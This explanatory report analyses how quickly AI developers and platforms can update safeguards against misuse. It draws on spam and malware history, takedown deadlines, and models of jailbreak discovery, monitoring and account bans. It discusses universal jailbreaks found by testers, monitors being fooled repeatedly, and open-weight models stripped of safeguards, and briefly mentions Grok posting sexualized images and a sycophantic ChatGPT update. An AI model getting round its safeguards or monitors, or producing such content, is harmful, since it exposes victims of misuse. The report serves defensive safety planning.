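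Some of the newer versions were much harder to match. People had mixed the sounds of the attacks into songs or laid symbols from video games over the footage. Others had rebuilt the scene inside a game and added the original audio. Matching by soundtrack is little help when an attacker plays popular music, as the Christchurch gunman did. Squire had to discard more than 50,000 matches with unrelated videos that used the same songs.

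The video site Vimeo removed six copies within a day of Squire's team reporting them. Months later the team found ten more, and Vimeo removed those within a few days. X took 17 days to answer reports about 13 videos, then said none of them broke its rules. It removed 12 after the team asked for comment. X's delay had little to do with technology, since it could clearly delete the videos once it decided to.

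### Learning from fewer examples

A fingerprint requires only one example, but it can't detect the next attack. In December 2021, Meta, Facebook's owner, announced an AI system designed to learn to detect a new kind of harm from far fewer examples than its older systems needed.

Few-Shot Learner started from a large model already trained on general text and past violations of Meta's rules. Staff could then give it a few labeled examples of a new harm, or only a written description. Meta said this would let the system act on new kinds of harmful content within weeks instead of months.

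Meta's Few-Shot Learner was an early version of the idea behind policy-reading guards. Less than two years later, OpenAI promised that GPT-4 would cut the time needed for policy changes to hours. The promised times fell quickly, but they come from announcements, and neither company published a record alongside them of how long it took to deal with a series of real new harms. It is unclear how often Few-Shot Learner met its target or whether Meta still uses it.

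### Deadlines in law

Some governments now set deadlines for platforms to remove content. Under an EU regulation that took effect in June 2022, a national authority can order a company to remove terrorist content within one hour. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request from the person shown to remove an intimate image published without their consent. The act also covers AI-generated images, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for these requests.

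Both deadlines start when the company receives the order or request, so they don't count the time before anyone complains. If a woman finds and reports a fake nude of herself five days after someone posted it, and the platform uses its full 48 hours, the image stays up for a week. Facebook would have met the EU's deadline after the Christchurch attack, since it removed the original video within minutes of hearing from the police, but by then a copy was already on another site.

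An ordinary user's report doesn't trigger the EU's one-hour deadline either, so X could take 17 days to answer Squire's reports without breaching it, though other EU rules on illegal content might still apply. Vimeo acted within a day without an official order. These few reports can't show how well platforms comply with formal orders, but they suggest that a short deadline matters most at companies that wouldn't otherwise act.

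Short deadlines also encourage platforms to remove too much, because a company risks a penalty for leaving up illegal material but usually only a complaint for deleting a lawful post. The EU regulation exempts material published for journalism, research or education, but recognizing it takes judgment, and an hour leaves little time for that. Civil liberties groups have raised a similar objection to the Take It Down Act, which gives people no formal way to contest a false request. Wrongful removals are hard to count because someone has to review the deleted posts. Facebook knew that some people were sharing the Christchurch video to condemn it, but it didn't say how many of the 1.5 million copies were shared for that reason.

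A deadline for removing content also does not require a company to repair the system that produced it. A chatbot developer could delete every explicit fake within 48 hours of a request and leave the image generator unchanged. At the rate Grok was posting sexualized images in early January 2026, it would have posted about 400,000 more in 48 hours.

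## When does a faster update reduce harm?

A faster update prevents the most harm when misuse is spreading quickly and attackers would need a long time to find another way past the safeguards. It helps much less when a single successful attack could be catastrophic, and it can't protect a model that people have already downloaded.

### Harm during the delay

The harm done before a fix is the rate of successful misuse, added up from the first success until the fix protects users. If the rate starts at *r* a day and grows steadily, the total after *T* days is

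*H* = *r*(e^(*kT*) − 1)/*k*

*k* is the growth rate, 0.693 divided by the number of days the misuse takes to double. If the misuse doesn't grow, the total is *r* times *T*.

Suppose misuse starts at ten successes a day. The table shows the total successes before the fix for a method that spreads slowly and one that spreads fast.

| Delay | Doubles every 30 days | Doubles every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
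| 10 days to notice, 2 to fix | 138 | 1,818 |
| 10 days to notice, 1 to fix | 125 | 1,277 |
| 5 days to notice, 2 to fix | 76 | 298 |

Shortening the delay by a day removes its last day, when misuse is most common. Saving one day of repair prevents 13 misuses in the slow case and 541 in the fast case. A day of detection and a day of repair count equally in the formula, so halving detection time helps more here only because detection takes longer. If the company took two days to notice the problem and ten to fix it, it should focus on speeding up the repair.

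Detection time also depends on how popular the misuse is, because popular misuse is easier to notice. Sangfor's clustering system needs 30 similar conversations to detect misuse. In the example above, the fast method would reach 30 successes in about two days, and a two-day repair would then allow 59 more. Halving the repair time would prevent about 35 misuses, while halving the number of conversations needed would prevent 30. For the slow method, lowering the number of conversations would help more than shortening the repair.

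Average delays can hide the cases that nobody notices for a very long time. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws that take a random time to discover and repair. In one version of the model, each attacker attracts others. The average number of attacks per flaw is finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws, and more slowly than defenders repair them once discovered. Otherwise, the few flaws that stay open longest attract so many attacks that the average is infinite.

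For AI misuse that doubles every two days, this would require an average detection time below 2.9 days, however fast the repair. For misuse that doubles every 30 days, the limit would be 43 days. Real misuse eventually stops growing because it runs out of interested people, and the researchers also study a version in which interest fades. But attacks can grow very fast before that. They cite a 2026 campaign in which someone used hundreds of AI agents to exploit flaws in PaperCut, a print management program. The agents broke into their first real system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems.

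Backlogs also add delay in the model. If a team can fix one flaw a day and discovers 0.8 new ones a day, flaws queue up and are fixed an average of five days after discovery. If speed costs the same for discovery and repair, the best plan makes the average time to discover a flaw equal to the average time from discovery to fix. A company that repairs its guard in 16 hours but takes ten days to notice a problem is probably spending too little on detection.

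### When attackers look for another way in

After a fix, attackers usually look for a new variant of the attack. Let *A* be the time they need to find one, and *D* the time from its first use to a working fix. If these periods alternate, the system is vulnerable for a fraction *D*/(*A* + *D*) of the time.

| *A* divided by *D* | *A*, if a fix takes 16 hours | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 hours | 80% |
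| 1 | 16 hours | 50% |
| 4 | 64 hours | 20% |
| 19 | 13 days | 5% |
| 99 | 66 days | 1% |

Sangfor's repair time is 16 hours. If the company also takes ten days to notice each variant, the share in the last row rises from 1% to 14%.

Estimates of *A* vary widely. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. Yet Anthropic's testers had spent a combined 1,700 working hours on its January 2026 classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Ten people working in parallel could do that much work in 170 hours each, so *A* falls as more attackers join.

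*A* also differs between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. A search that finds nothing gives only a lower limit on *A*, since a better attacker might succeed. Where attackers already have several working jailbreaks, *A* is effectively zero, and fixing one of them quickly achieves little.

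A fix that blocks a whole family of variants makes *A* longer. If blocking one exact wording takes 4 hours and attackers need 2 hours to reword it, the system is open two-thirds of the time. Retraining the guard on the whole family might take 24 hours, but if attackers then need 10 days to find a different method, the system is open only 9% of the time. Blocking individual wordings while the guard retrains would lower that to about 6%. In general, the broader fix is better if it lengthens the attackers' search by a larger factor than it lengthens the repair.

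All of this assumes that the developer eventually notices each variant. Since 2012, security researchers have studied what happens when the defender can't see an intrusion, using a game called FlipIt in which two players secretly take control of a system from each other. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) explains that a player's payoff is the share of time in control, minus a penalty for each move. A defender who can't see an intrusion may still do well to update on a schedule, which is a good reason to retrain a guard regularly even when nobody has reported a problem.

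### Planning for the attacker's reply

Developers can also try to predict the next disguise. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formalizes this idea, using spam as its example, as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter harmful messages but not harmless ones. Every alteration reduces what the adversary gains from a message. The adversary finds the alteration that gets the message through with the smallest reduction, and makes it only if some gain remains. The classifier therefore calculates how likely it is that a spammer produced a given message by disguising another one.

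The researchers tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary Bayesian filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, it missed all 481. The filter designed to catch disguised spam missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. The ordinary filter missed 408 of those messages, and the filter designed to catch disguised spam missed 164.

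These results depend on five assumptions:

- Both sides know everything relevant about each other, including how the original classifier works and what each alteration costs.
- The adversary believes that the classifier doesn't expect disguises.
- The classifier expects the adversary to choose the best disguise available.
- Nobody has tampered with the original training data.
- Alterations never have a negative cost, and making a change in two steps never costs less than making it directly.

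Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and instead study how attackers can learn about a classifier. People attacking a chatbot learn mostly by sending requests and seeing which ones get through, so banning accounts that probe this way slows them down. The second assumption also looks weak for AI services, because attackers can read developers' announcements about retraining.

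When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, the two never reached a stable point. Innocent words that the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them. Over time the words looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. SpamAssassin's developers may have seen a similar cycle when old tricks returned. A developer that correctly predicts an adversary's next response still has to keep updating.

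### Linking jailbreak effort to expected harm

Neither model so far says how much harm a jailbreak does. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to calculate it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns novices with less than $30,000 who want to cause large-scale harm and would need an AI assistant's help for weeks. A hypothetical developer takes these steps:

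1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Testers try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how long this takes and adds the time that account bans would cost.
3. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does.
4. The developer calculates the expected harm with no assistant and with the protected one. The difference is the assistant's contribution.
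5. The developer releases the assistant only if this is below a set threshold. It keeps testing after release, and if the risk is heading past the threshold, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

The expected yearly harm in step 4 is

*n* × *L* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *n* is the number of attempts, *L* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. Safeguards work by making each level of *p* take longer to reach.

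Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and anyone who gets all the answers they need has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 10 weeks and half of the people persist that long, so the expected number of successes is five a year. If jailbreaking adds 20 weeks and only one person in 50 persists for all 30 weeks, that number falls to 0.2.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly removes all protection. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because people need time to use the assistant's help. A one-month response is fast enough if the developer notices the jailbreak within about two months. The hypothetical developer also trains its safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. In this scenario, cutting that interval to 12 hours would hardly change the risk, but overlooking the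 jailbreak for three months would allow the risk to cross the threshold.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain numbers, and they call the one-month limit arbitrary. The model's weakest assumption is probably that a newly released jailbreak doesn't affect how many people attempt the harm, or when. A well-publicized jailbreak might attract people who wouldn't have tried otherwise. The model also treats attempts as independent, although people can share jailbreaks and the answers they get.

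The simulation also treats a model with broken safeguards as though it had none. This assumption looks sounder, though it would be too pessimistic if jailbreaks made models much less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that more capable models lose less of their capability when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five, lost very little under nearly all the jailbreaks when set to reason as much as possible.

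The argument also assumes that successful misuse takes at least two weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't update fast enough to stop quicker kinds of harm, and they leave that problem open.

### When a few answers are enough

The number of answers an attacker needs matters just as much for account bans. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* gives an example in which making a biological weapon takes 100 answers and monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each request. The chance of catching the attacker before they finish is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If they needed only five answers, it would be 23%.

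The 99.4% figure is probably too optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that each request has an independent chance of getting caught. A jailbreak that fools the monitor once may well fool it every time. Even if the figure is right, about one person in 200 would get through. Redwood Research therefore suggests that a company with more than three open FBI investigations into bioweapon attempts should shut down the service or make its monitoring much more reliable. It is less worried about individual cybercrime requests, since AI mostly helps hackers by saving labor. Keeping the damage under $100 million might only require limiting successful requests to fewer than 100,000.

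An update also can't prevent harm from answers the system has already given. Someone who obtained instructions before the fix can use them months later or pass them on. If the company kept logs of its traffic, it can search for people who used the jailbreak and warn the police, but this works only if it finds them before they act.

### Models that nobody can update centrally

The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can publish a better version but can't replace the copies people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Users can also switch off any guard that comes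 with an open-weight model, or retrain the model to stop refusing.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the platform had more than 6,500 models in July whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. In October, Hugging Face took down one that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but similar models stayed up.

Developers therefore have to test and strengthen safeguards before release. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to do this, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic was still able to remove the model's restrictions in September, and that the model then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

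*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing the worst that people could do by modifying a model, and notes that current safeguards typically fail such tests. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may give longer-lasting protection, because the model then contains less dangerous information. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, though an attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

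Open-weight models also limit what updates to a closed service can achieve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar gap of about four months. Within hours, a company might stop its model from helping with a cyberattack technique, but half a year later attackers may be able to get the same help from a model on their own computers. Fast updates to the closed service still give defenders more time to repair the software that attackers would target.

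### How far the comparison with spam and malware goes

A company that runs its own AI model has some advantages that email providers and antivirus companies lacked. It can update the guard for most users at once, while antivirus companies had to get new signatures onto millions of computers. It can also see the requests that attackers send while they look for a jailbreak and ban the accounts involved, whereas spammers could test their messages privately on a free copy of SpamAssassin.

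Attackers can avoid some detection by practicing on open-weight models, where the company can't see them, and then trying only their best prompts on the company's service. Zero data retention for some customers also limits what the company can search afterward.

The comparison works best for common misuse with visible victims, such as scams or Grok's sexualized images, where each day saved prevents a measurable amount of harm. It works much less well for biological weapons, because a company might see only a few serious attempts in a year, too few for clustering to pick up, and there would be no victim to report them.

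A miss can also do far more harm with biological weapons than with spam. Dalvi and colleagues could reasonably call one missed spam message "relatively insignificant", and a spam filter that lets through one message in 200 is good. With biological weapons, the first successful misuse might be the one that does serious harm, so the company needs its own testers to find the jailbreak before anyone has misused it.
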